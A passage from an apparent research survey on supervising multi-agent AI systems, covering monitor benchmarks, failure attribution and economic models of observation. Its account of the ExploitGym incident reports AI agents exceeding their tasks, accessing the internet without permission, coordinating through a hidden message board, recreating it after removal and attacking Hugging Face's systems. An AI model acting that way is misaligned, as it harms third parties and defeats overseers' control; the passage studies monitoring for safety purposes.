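Subagents can also make conflicting changes. The copying subagent might rename a column from "customer_id" to "client_id" while the subagent adapting the application writes code that looks for "customer_id". Each passes its own tests because each tests against its own version of the database. A list of what every subagent changed or relied on would expose the conflict and be far shorter than the records. But if one subagent stores prices with tax included and another adds tax when it displays them, the list shows the same column name for both and doesn't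 reveal the conflict. To find it, the supervisor has to know what each subagent took the column to mean.

A subtask can also succeed while defeating the goal it was meant to serve. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that reviews a company's software subscriptions. It cancels a cheap tool that hardly anyone uses, which closes the gap in the budget but breaks a connection that another tool depends on. In another example, the agent converts every contract to a monthly cost so that it can compare them. This is sensible in itself, but it hides an annual contract's automatic renewal next week, which was the reason for the review. Both examples come from a data company, Surge AI, and illustrate how a single agent can lose track of its goals at different levels. They don't show how often this happens,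 but the same mistakes could easily occur between an orchestrator and its subagents.

A supervisor would need to know the goal to catch the missed deadline, and the other subagents' records might not help at all. With the two backups, by contrast, knowing only the goal did not help a local monitor. Sometimes even the goal and the records together are not enough. Ritchie and colleagues also describe a list of spending that an agent compiled from the finance department's workbook. The list was consistent but omitted subscriptions that employees had paid for with their own cards. If no subagent looked at the card payments, a supervisor could read every record and the whole plan without finding the missing subscriptions.

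### When local checks are enough

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied when people who work together need to share what they know. Their *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) defines a team as a group whose members have the same goal but see different things and make different decisions. Because the goal is shared, the theory leaves out conflicts of interest and deals only with information.

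They often work with payoffs that are quadratic in the members' actions. In a simple case with two members, member 1 chooses a₁ and member 2 chooses a₂, and the team receives

2x₁a₁ + 2x₂a₂ − a₁² − a₂² − 2q · a₁a₂

x₁ and x₂ describe the members' local circumstances. Let them be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each member see only their own. The constant q, between −1 and 1, measures how much one member's action affects the value of the other's. If the members are ordering server capacity from a supplier that raises its price as total orders grow, q is positive.

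When the members can't communicate, each does best to choose a = x, because the other's action is zero on average. The team's expected payoff is then 2. When both see x₁ and x₂, the best actions satisfy a₁ + q·a₂ = x₁ and a₂ + q·a₁ = x₂, and the expected payoff rises to 2/(1 − q²). The proportional gain from sharing information is therefore q²/(1 − q²), so even free and perfect communication is worth very little if the members' decisions barely affect each other. The gain is zero if q is 0, about 1% if q is 0.1, 33% if q is 0.5, and over 400% if q is 0.9.

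The same logic applies when a supervisor decides which subagents to stop. Local checks are enough if nothing outside a subtask affects whether it is bad, and the other subagents' records contain no evidence about it. Four subagents that each translate a different manual come close to meeting both conditions. The second condition can fail even when the tasks are separate. For example, if a network fault disconnects several subagents at once, the other subagents' records contain evidence about why any one of them lost its connection.

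Ju tried to estimate how much organisational work has parts that combine without conflict, using a theorem from distributed computing, the study of programs that run on many machines. According to the theorem, machines can do a task without coordination exactly when the task is monotonic, meaning that new information never invalidates an earlier valid conclusion. Collecting market reports from five regions is monotonic because a sixth report doesn't invalidate the first five. Dividing a budget isn't, because a later claim can make an earlier allocation impossible.

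Handing work from one agent to the next is also monotonic, as long as results arrive in the right order and later steps don't require earlier ones to change. Feedback keeps the task monotonic if it only adds to earlier work. In the migration, if a check finds 400 missing records, the copying subagent can add them without changing its other work. The task becomes non-monotonic if the check finds that the subagent misread every date, because the copy would then have to change, and so might the application code built on it.

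Ju applied the criterion to 65 business workflows from a catalogue kept by the American Productivity & Quality Center, dividing each among two to five agents. Ju classed 48 of them (74%) as monotonic, of which 39 needed no coordination and 9 needed only the right order. The other 17 all involved dividing a limited resource, such as money, staff or stock. The share of monotonic workflows ranged from 57% in finance to 100% in risk and compliance, though each category had only a handful of workflows.

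The finding about shared resources is partly a result of the method. The first question on Ju's checklist is whether the subtasks draw on a shared pool, and a yes is enough to classify the workflow as non-monotonic. The later questions, about conflicts and dependence on another agent's output, didn't add any workflow without a shared pool, which is more informative. Ju also classified the workflows alone and counted borderline cases as non-monotonic.

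The 74% depends on how Ju divided the workflows. When Ju reclassified ten of them under other reasonable assumptions, three switched between monotonic and non-monotonic. Dividing a budget in advance, such as the hour of downtime, can remove the need for coordination, while allowing a reviewer to overturn earlier work can create it. An orchestrator that writes a good plan can therefore reduce the need for a wider view. The figure also drops to 42% for 13,417 tasks from O*NET, an American database of what people do in their jobs. A language model classified those tasks after Ju had tested it against the labels for the 65 workflows. Most O*NET entries describe one person's work, so the model also had to generate a way for a team to divide it. Neither percentage is a fixed property of office work, because both depend on how the work is divided.

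Ju measured whether agents need to coordinate, not whether a monitor needs to see them together. The two questions are related because correct parts of a monotonic task combine into a correct whole. A supervisor who has verified every part has therefore verified the result, though the work may still be wasteful, as when Anthropic's subagents duplicated each other's research. This reasoning assumes that the agents keep to the division of work. If they start to influence each other in unintended ways, the supervisor may need a cross-agent view even when the task is separable in principle.

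### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, the AI company OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but many of them exchanged messages through an improvised message board on one of OpenAI's internal services. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

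OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report show how people in different places noticed different parts of the problem. OpenAI lacked a view across agents. There was no joint task, so there was no global plan for a monitor to consult.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and agents accessing the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage were still unaware of the board's existence and importance |
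| 27 June | On-call responders, after an automatic alert | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym agents and the message board | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders, after the internal service had failed | Signs that agents had taken control of the service | Took it offline and had it rebuilt; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI staff | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of an attack on its systems | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
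| 19 July | Security staff, after an automatic alert | Unusual activity involving internal credentials, which they traced to ExploitGym | Began stopping the runs, but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Both companies | The same credentials in both investigations | Connected the two incidents |

In July, The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, drawing on Reuters reporting, reported a gap of a week or more between the first signs and the discovery of the connection. OpenAI's August account places the first signs earlier, in late May, which makes the gap about eight weeks.

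In the most striking failure to share information, the responders of 27 June knew about the message board but the leaders of the 5 July response did not. Those leaders treated the outage as a compromised service that needed repair. Rebuilding the service erased the board, but the agents had made another by 8 July. As in the backup example, the missing information was small. The June responders, or the team that had seen the board in May, could have told the leaders in one sentence that agents from supposedly separate runs were in contact.

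The resemblance is limited, though. Each backup monitor's observation was worthless by itself, whereas anyone who knows that a test is supposed to be isolated would be alarmed to see an agent leaving messages for others. The responders in June had such evidence and let the run continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes a company that missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. A wider view would have helped with the signs it missed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

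The scale of the activity was visible only by looking at many agents together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports findings by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. One agent acted as coordinator, sending hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to the coordinator, often through other agents. A monitor reading a single agent's record might see that agent accept a request from an unfamiliar agent, but not that one agent was directing so many others.

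Some agents also ran experiments that risked failure on their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. Such an experiment could look like incompetence when viewed in isolation. The numbers are approximate because METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the material and considered those agents often unreliable.

Other evidence suggests that local monitors could have caught much of the attack. METR found agents that recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. A monitor assigned to any one of them could have raised an alarm without knowing about the rest. But OpenAI did not run its monitors of written reasoning on these evaluations. According to The Decoder, the evaluation system had no monitoring by default, and staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of data. In a New York Times report carried by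 DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees said they had emailed executives months before the attack to warn that the newest models lacked appropriate monitoring during testing. They said the executives answered that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible. An OpenAI spokesman told the newspaper that the company takes safety concerns seriously.

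OpenAI claims that the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident. One of them, auto-review, has a second model check an agent's tool calls if they need special permissions. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Auto-review judges individual calls, so this would be a success for a very local check. OpenAI also says that its monitors of written reasoning, as of late August, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. By then, OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to get better at recognising this behaviour, so the claim doesn't show what the monitors of early July would have caught.

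OpenAI's reports don't describe any outside test of these claims. METR's investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its contents was outside the scope of their work. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done and whom they had affected, which is a separate question from whether a particular safeguard would have worked.

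Even an alert a day earlier would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run in response to the alert of 27 June. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible reason to escalate. If OpenAI is right about its safeguards, a monitor on each agent would have been enough to raise the first alarm in July, and the cross-agent view would have mattered mainly for seeing how many agents had to be stopped.

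## Do AI monitors judge better when they are shown more?

Suppose the checking subagent in the database migration logs the line "99,600 of 100,000 rows match", and the deletion starts anyway. A monitor can miss this fault in three ways. It may never receive the subagent's record, it may overlook that one line among thousands, or it may read the line without realising that the deletion should have waited. Showing the monitor more material helps only in the first case, and it can make the monitor more likely to overlook the line. This is consistent with Blackwell's guarantee, which assumes that the reader makes perfect use of the information it receives.

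### AgentMonBench

Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test whether a monitor can identify decisions the user should check and point to the evidence for them. It contains 300 software-engineering examples in three subsets of 100.

SpecGAP tests whether monitors can spot requirements missing from the instructions. The researchers took detailed task documents that came with working code and deleted about five requirements from each document, 484 in all. The monitor gets the shortened document and the code, and has to name behaviour that the code implements but the document no longer specifies. A deleted requirement might cover how to score unanswered questions, a choice that can reverse a ranking of AI models. AI models traced each deleted requirement to the code in two independent ways, and human reviewers picked the better of the two traces or rewrote it. Two reviewers independently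 agreed on 447 of the 484 (92%).

SilentSwap leaves the document intact and changes the code, altering five behaviours in each program. For example, a program might accept an answer with a similar meaning where the document requires an exact match. Each change had to pass the program's existing tests but fail a new test for that behaviour. SilentSwap ran each new test on four versions of the program: one with no changes, one with only the change being tested, one with only the other four changes, and one with all five. The test had to fail on the two versions that contained its own change and pass on the other two. Reviewers agreed on 468 of the 500 changes (94%).

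FeedbackTrace uses 100 real sessions, averaging about 54,000 tokens, in which a programmer objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor reads the session up to the objection, then has to name the decision the user most needed to check and cite one or two pieces of evidence. The objection helped the researchers find the decision, but the evidence for it had to come from earlier in the session. Reviewers agreed on 93 of the 100 sessions.

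Eight models did these tasks with the raw material and again with the same material organised as a graph. The raw material was either a session in chronological order or a set of code files that the monitor could search and read. A program builds the graph using fixed rules and no language model. It first groups pieces of evidence into behaviours. A behaviour in a session consists of what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported, while a behaviour in code consists of a condition, an operation and a result. The program then groups related behaviours and links the groups, for instance where one function calls another. It keeps a reference to the source of every piece of evidence.

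The table gives two scores from 0 to 1 for each subset, with results for the raw material before the arrow and results for the graph after it. Two AI judges graded whether the monitor had identified the right thing, and a fixed rule checked whether it had pointed to the right place.

| Monitor | SpecGAP: missing requirement | SpecGAP: place in code | SilentSwap: what changed | SilentSwap: place in code | FeedbackTrace: decision | FeedbackTrace: evidence |
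|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.305 → 0.418 | 0.268 → 0.288 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.460 → 0.485 | 0.530 → 0.570 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.309 → 0.462 | 0.583 → 0.603 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 | 0.540 → 0.580 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.501 → 0.569 | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 | 0.550 → 0.610 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.368 → 0.409 | 0.223 → 0.268 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 | 0.480 → 0.600 |
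| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.459 → 0.469 | 0.125 → 0.155 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 | 0.540 → 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.171 → 0.360 | 0.135 → 0.160 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 | 0.340 → 0.370 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.497 → 0.603 | 0.690 → 0.730 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 | 0.550 → 0.610 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.498 → 0.581 | 0.678 → 0.710 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 | 0.510 → 0.570 |

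The study's three other measures give 72 comparisons. Monitors scored higher with the graph in 67 of them, tied in one and scored lower in four. GPT-5.6 Sol was no better at describing what had changed in SilentSwap. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash became slightly worse at naming missing requirements and asking useful questions about them, according to only one of the two judges. GPT-5.6 Terra became slightly worse at identifying the decision in FeedbackTrace and choosing sufficient evidence for it, according to both judges. None of these scores fell by more than 0.025.

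Seven of the eight models were worse at naming missing requirements with an older kind of graph, RepoGraph, than with the raw code. RepoGraph organises code by where functions are defined and which functions call them.

### Having the evidence, finding it and understanding it

A program with fixed rules derives the graph from the raw material, so the graph adds no information. By Blackwell's result, a perfect reader would gain nothing from it. On FeedbackTrace, the monitor receives the whole session at once in either form, so the gain there shows that these monitors failed to use evidence they already had. On the code subsets, the monitor has a limited number of rounds of searching and reading, so the graph also affects which code it sees. All eight models ran with extended reasoning switched off or set low, and they might need less help at a higher setting.

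Finding the right place and understanding it are separate skills. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changes in SilentSwap rose from 0.464 to 0.671, while its score for describing them stayed at 0.598. (The second score is strict, because a monitor gets nothing for a program unless it describes at least four of the five changes correctly.)

Sun and colleagues also examined why three of the monitors still failed with the graph. On the code subsets, the monitor never received the necessary code in 19% to 31% of failures, according to the first judge's scores, either because it hadn't opened the file or because the graph left out the relevant part. In the remaining failures, and in every failure on FeedbackTrace, the monitor had the evidence but still gave a wrong or incomplete answer. The researchers class these as failures of judgment, but that category doesn't distinguish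 between monitors that overlooked the evidence and monitors that misunderstood it.

Monitors' accuracy can fall as records lengthen. Working from the raw record, the same three monitors cited correct evidence an average of 67% of the time on the shortest third of FeedbackTrace sessions and 42% on the longest third. The graph raised the rate on the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points, still short of the rate on the shortest. Longer sessions may also be harder for reasons other than length. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that monitors given only part of an agent's record sometimes detected sabotage better than monitors given all of it.

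Every example so far called for the user's attention. To measure false alarms, Sun and colleagues gave the three monitors 100 examples from each subset, 50 that called for attention and 50 that didn't. These were the results on FeedbackTrace.

| Monitor | Raw record: detection / false alarms | Graph: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% / 88% | 94% / 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% / 40% | 58% / 30% |
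| GLM-5.3 | 46% / 36% | 54% / 16% |

With the raw record, the detection rate exceeded the false alarm rate by 2 points for Luna and by 10 points for the other two monitors. With 50 sessions of each kind, gaps that small can easily arise by chance, so none of the three was clearly better than guessing. The graph widened the gap to 38 points for GLM-5.3. Across all three subsets, it raised the detection rate in all nine comparisons and lowered the false alarm rate in eight. In the ninth, Luna on SilentSwap, the false alarm rate rose from 52% to 58%.

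Even GLM-5.3 with the graph would tire users with false alarms. If 1% of sessions contained a decision that the user should check, about 97% of its alarms would be false.

AgentMonBench doesn't establish whether knowing the global plan helps, because the monitor sees the same task document or user messages in both conditions and only how these are organised changes. The examples also concern code or a single agent's session, with no orchestrator dividing the work.

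One part of the study does come close to the question. The graph method normally uses the task document to rank the files and to place passages of the document beside the matching code. Switching this off for three monitors lowered their scores for locating changes in SilentSwap by between 0.15 and 0.21. The monitors still had the whole document, but they no longer had help using it to decide where to look. Similarly, a monitor of the migration might gain more from seeing "deletion waits for the check" next to the deletion command and the result of the check than from having the plan at the top of a long input.

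### Which agent caused the failure, and when?

In research on failure attribution, a model reads the log of a group of agents that failed at a task and has to identify which agent caused the failure and at which step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset for this, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If the copying subagent skips 400 records and the run would have succeeded without that mistake, skipping them is the decisive error, no matter how many agents later built on the bad copy.

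People find this hard too. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the labels, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their cases before the group discussed them.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of showing the log to a model. In one, the model reads the whole log and then answers. In another, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In a third, binary search, it repeatedly chooses which half of the log contains the error. The results of binary search mostly fell between those of the other two.

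The table shows results for GPT-4o, the main model in the 2025 study, and for Claude Opus 5, which *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested on the same data. Neither model was given the correct answer to the task the agents had failed. The "generated" logs have at most 10 steps and come from agents designed by an algorithm. The "hand-crafted" logs have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a system designed by people.

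| Model and method | Agent, generated | Step, generated | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, step by step | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
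| Claude Opus 5, influence graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that models were better at identifying the agent at fault when they read the whole log at once, but better at finding the exact step when they went through the log step by step. They explain that blaming the right agent requires comparing the conduct of several, whereas models struggle to pick one detail out of a long text. Consistent with this, models that read the whole log came within five steps of the error in 43% of the hand-crafted logs, against 34% for the step-by-step method. Combining the methods worked better than using either alone. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then went through that agent's steps one by one. This raised accuracy on the exact step to 12%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once.

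The pattern is different for Opus 5. Reading everything at once worked better for identifying both the agent and the step on the short logs, while going step by step worked better for both on the long ones. This may mean that stronger models can use a full log if it is short enough. But there are only 58 hand-crafted logs, and the two methods differ on them by five logs for the agent and two for the step.

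Models have improved a lot since 2025 but still miss many decisive steps. *CatchBench* (2026) tested eleven models on a similar task, with a limit on the length of each step. GPT-5.5 named the right step in 45% of failed runs. In separate tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%. *Adaptive Influence Graphs* got better results than plain reading by organising the log, as Sun and colleagues did with theirs. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), finding the step remains much harder than finding the agent with every method it compares.

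Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible explanations, and finds that models do well when the scoring allows for this. Scores can also overstate how good a method is. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled step distorts results, because a method that has learned where errors usually occur can score points without understanding the log. A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids part of the problem. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only those that made the run fail, which gave them 12,326 runs with a known cause. However, inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own.

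### Knowing the correct answer

Zhang and colleagues also ran each method with the correct answer to the task, which, like a plan, tells the monitor something about what the principal wanted. Having the answer improved accuracy at finding the agent in all six comparisons. The largest gain was for binary search on the hand-crafted logs, from 36% to 52%. For finding the step, accuracy rose in three comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in one, although Zhang and colleagues write that the answer improved accuracy in every case.

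This difference makes some sense. If the correct answer is 42 and one agent reported 17, a monitor that knows the answer has reason to suspect that agent. Knowing the answer helps less with finding which of the agent's twenty steps went wrong.

### A description of the system

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test with and without the plan. The researchers collected 220 failures from three agent systems and recorded more than Who&When does. Each trace includes the output of every step, the inputs the acting agent received, and a description of the system. The description covers the task instruction, the agents' roles, prompts and tools, and the system's design. They removed the inputs, the description or both, and measured how often GPT-4o still correctly named the agent and step at fault. GPT-4o either read everything at once or used tools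 to look up particular steps.

| Material | Everything at once: agent / step | With look-up tools: agent / step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 51% / 16% | 54% / 17% |
| Outputs and description | 54% / 18% | 56% / 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 55% / 21% | 57% / 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and description | 62% / 28% | 66% / 30% |

The 76% improvement that the paper headlines is the relative increase from 17% to 30% in the last column. The inputs matter because they show what information each agent had. If the deletion subagent removed the wrong table, its input shows whether the orchestrator gave it the wrong name or it misread the right one.

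Adding the description to the outputs alone gained only 2 or 3 percentage points, which is four to seven runs out of 220 and may be noise. Adding it when the monitor also had the inputs gained between 7 and 9 points. Knowing what an agent was supposed to do seems to help a monitor more when the monitor can also see what the agent had to work with. If this holds for plans, a monitor given the plan but only the subagents' final messages would miss much of the plan's benefit.

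This result may not apply to plans, because the description isn't a full global plan. Removing it doesn't hide the goal either, since the inputs usually repeat the task instruction. The labels also depend on the agents' roles. If a verifier was supposed to catch an earlier agent's error and didn't, Chen and colleagues blame the verifier. A monitor that doesn't know who was responsible for checking will sometimes name the wrong agent for that reason alone. Finally, GPT-4o had the correct answer in this comparison and every run had failed, so the results don't show whether a description reduces false alarms.

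Mistakes in planning were especially hard to trace. In Magentic-One, the method with look-up tools found 52% of the decisive steps that came in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early error, such as a bad division of the task, may cause no visible trouble until a later step fails.

### Few direct tests of the plan

Few experiments compare monitors with and without the task specification or the plan, and the closest ones also change something else. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), monitors caught more malicious tasks when they saw the task instruction and the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. For example, one agent's command to copy a user's pictures into an upload folder looked harmless on its own. But the monitors got the instruction and the reasoning together, so either could have produced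 the gain. The instruction for a malicious task may also reveal the malice directly, whereas an honest company's plan wouldn't reveal that a subagent had gone wrong.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines whether a monitor can tell from models' written reasoning that they were trained to exceed a length limit. For one model, gpt-oss-20b, the monitor's score was about 0.3 when the task prompt stated the limit and about 0.15 when it didn't. This fits the idea that a monitor needs to know the rule. However, the two scores come from different training runs, and the model's reasoning was about twice as long in the run without the stated limit, so the monitored model differed as well as the prompt.

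Sun and colleagues added their graph to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, along with prompts and checklists that made the agent compare its work with the plan. In one of five test tasks, Codex without these additions reported that extra training data had raised a classifier's accuracy from 71.7% to 75%. With them, it found that 8 of the 80 extra examples were derived from the data used to measure accuracy, told the user and kept the original classifier. Codex did each task only once in each condition, and the additions were tested only together, so the plan's contribution is unknown.

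A cleaner experiment would give the same monitor the same subagents' records with and without the plan, include both sound and faulty runs, and report detection and false alarm rates. It would also need faults that a monitor can detect only with the plan, such as a deletion in the wrong order or a planned backup that the orchestrator never assigned. To test whether monitors have trouble using the plan even when they have it, the experiment could give some monitors the whole plan in one block and show others each rule beside the actions it governs.

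## Can closer observation make the observed agents behave worse?

A monitor that reads stored records can't change what the agents did, but agents can respond to being watched while they work. Closer supervision may therefore change their behaviour as well as give a better view of it. The change is often welcome. For example, *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) cites research by Dee and Wyckoff in which a credible threat of dismissal led more low-performing teachers to leave and improved the later work of those who stayed.

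But economists have also found conditions under which a principal who sees more gets worse work. These findings are consistent with Holmström's informativeness principle, which assumes that the principal can commit in advance to how she will use each signal, something many supervisors can't do.

### Threats that are hard to carry out

*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that making information about an agent's performance easier to get can weaken the principal's threat of dismissal. In the model, the agent works for more than one period, wants to keep the job and has an ability that the principal doesn't know at the start. The principal can't commit to ignoring what she learns later. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) summarises the mechanism: the agent works hard partly to look able, and has less reason to work hard if the principal can measure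 ability more accurately.

An example with invented figures shows the trade-off. A company hires a contractor for two years. Half of all contractors are able, and only the contractor knows whether he is one of them. In the first year, an able contractor succeeds with probability 0.9 if he works hard and 0.5 if he doesn't. A less able one succeeds with probability 0.3 either way. Nobody works hard in the second year, because there is no third year to work for. An able contractor then succeeds with probability 0.5, a less able one with probability 0.3, and a replacement picked at random with probability 0.4.

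Suppose the company sees only whether the contractor succeeded. If able contractors work hard, only one in eight contractors who fail is able, and a contractor who fails would have a 32.5% chance of succeeding in the second year. The company does better with a replacement, so its threat to replace a contractor who fails is credible. Working hard raises an able contractor's chance of keeping the job by 40 percentage points, so he works hard if he values the job enough.

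Now suppose the company investigates and learns how able the contractor is. It will keep every able contractor, even one who failed, because 0.5 is better than 0.4. Able contractors know this, so they stop working hard.

| | Company sees the result only | Company also learns the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in year 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of success in year 2 | 43% | 45% |
| Expected successes over both years | 1.03 | 0.85 |

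The investigation does help the company choose whom to keep, which is why the second year improves slightly. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) describes the results of Crémer and others as bad for discipline and good for sorting. In this example, the company wouldn't gain by learning that an able contractor had been lazy either, unless the contract allowed it to fine him, because he would still be a better choice than a random replacement.

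If the company could commit to replacing everyone who fails, the investigation would do no harm. An arm's-length relationship can substitute for that commitment. A company that buys parts from an independent supplier knows less about why a delivery is late than one that runs its own workshop, and may find it easier to switch suppliers. A later paper, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2010), shows that cutting the flow of information can also give an agent stronger incentives to reveal what he knows.

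### Supervisors who are too tough

A principal can also lack the power to commit to leniency. Zhu (2018), in *Better Monitoring . . . Worse Productivity?*, studies a principal who observes the agent in private and then reports a pass or a fail, where a fail can lead to dismissal. His explanation starts from a simpler case. Effort costs the agent 1 unit. A bad signal appears with probability q₀ if the agent makes no effort and q₁ if he does, and the principal imposes a punishment p after each bad signal. The agent makes the effort if p · (q₀ − q₁) is at least 1, so the smallest sufficient punishment is

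p = 1/(q₀ − q₁)

An agent who makes the effort still gets a bad signal sometimes, and his expected punishment is

q₁ · p = q₁/(q₀ − q₁)

For example, a rare signal might appear 10% of the time without effort and 1% with it, and a common signal 60% without effort and 40% with it. The rare signal requires a punishment of about 11, but the hard-working agent bears only 0.11 on average. The common signal requires a punishment of only 5, but he bears 2 on average, 18 times as much. In Zhu's terms, the rare signal has more statistical power and the common one has more incentive power.

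Once the contract is in force, the principal benefits from the agent's effort and loses nothing by dismissing him. She therefore reports a fail after every bad signal, including the weak ones. Both sides foresee this when they write the contract, so they reduce the probability that a fail leads to dismissal. If most bad signals are weak, their best option may be to set that probability to zero, which leaves the agent no reason to make any effort. A principal can therefore end up worse off by adding a stream of weak signals to a good monitoring system. This result depends on the signals being private, because if both sides could see them, the contract could specify which ones count.

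Other work finds reasons for deliberately vague evaluation. *Vague by Design* (Ostrizek, 2019) studies a principal and an agent who are both learning how much effort matters. Precise evaluation makes it cheaper to motivate the agent today, but what both sides learn from it makes motivation more expensive later. The best evaluation in this setting always penalises bad performance and sometimes fails to recognise good performance. *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation* (Taylor and Yildirim, 2011) considers an evaluator who can't commit to a standard for accepting projects. If she knows each agent's ability, she sets the standard too low for able agents and too high for the rest. Blind review avoids this but gives up information that would help her choose projects.

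### Watching results and watching actions

Prat distinguishes information about an agent's action from information about its consequences. In his model, the agent is an expert whose ability is unknown even to himself. He gets a private signal about the state of the world and chooses one of two actions, which succeeds if it matches the state. The principal can't tie his pay to results in a long-term contract, and the expert cares only about how able she thinks he is.

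Prat's numerical example works as a story about an investment adviser. A share price is equally likely to rise or fall, and the adviser gets a signal about which will happen before recommending whether to buy. He is equally likely to be good or bad. A bad adviser's signal is right half the time, whichever way the price moves. A good adviser's signal is always right before a rise but right only half the time before a fall.

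If the client learns only whether the advice was right, the adviser does best to follow his signal. A bad adviser is then right half the time and a good one three-quarters of the time, so advice is right 5/8 of the time on average. Correct advice raises the client's estimate of the probability that the adviser is good from 1/2 to 3/5, and wrong advice lowers it to 1/3.

Now the client sees the advice as well. If advisers still followed their signals, she would estimate the probability that the adviser is good as follows.

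| Advice | Price rises | Price falls |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Don't buy | 0 | 1/2 |

A good adviser always foresees a price rise, so anyone who advised against buying before one must be bad. Recommending "buy" makes an adviser look better than advising against it if the price rises, and no worse if it falls, so even an adviser whose signal points to a fall recommends buying. Once every adviser does this, the advice is right only half the time, and the client learns nothing about which advisers are good.

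The harm arises only if one signal reflects much better on the adviser than the other. If good advisers also got the right signal at least three-quarters of the time before a fall, advisers could follow their signals under observation, and the client would gain from seeing the advice. Prat also proves that the client can safely see more of the actions if she can see more of the consequences, because only the fear of visible failure stops the adviser from conforming. This is a reason to look at decisions only after their results are known. Sweden has an old and strong freedom of information law, but according to Prat its citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out.

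The client finds such a rule hard to keep because, once the adviser has spoken, she always gains by looking. She gains most in the cases where the adviser's expectation that she will look worsens the advice most.

Prat's evidence from finance is suggestive at best. He cites a comparison in which American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds did, even though pension fund managers are observed more closely. Professional investors discuss strategy with them, while investors in mutual funds usually go by annual returns. The two types of fund also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that closer observation lowered returns.

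### Supervisors who overrule

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the damage comes from what the principal does with her knowledge. She has formal authority, the right to decide which of several projects to carry out. If she knows nothing about the projects, she approves whatever the agent proposes, because a random choice could be disastrous. The agent then has what they call real authority.

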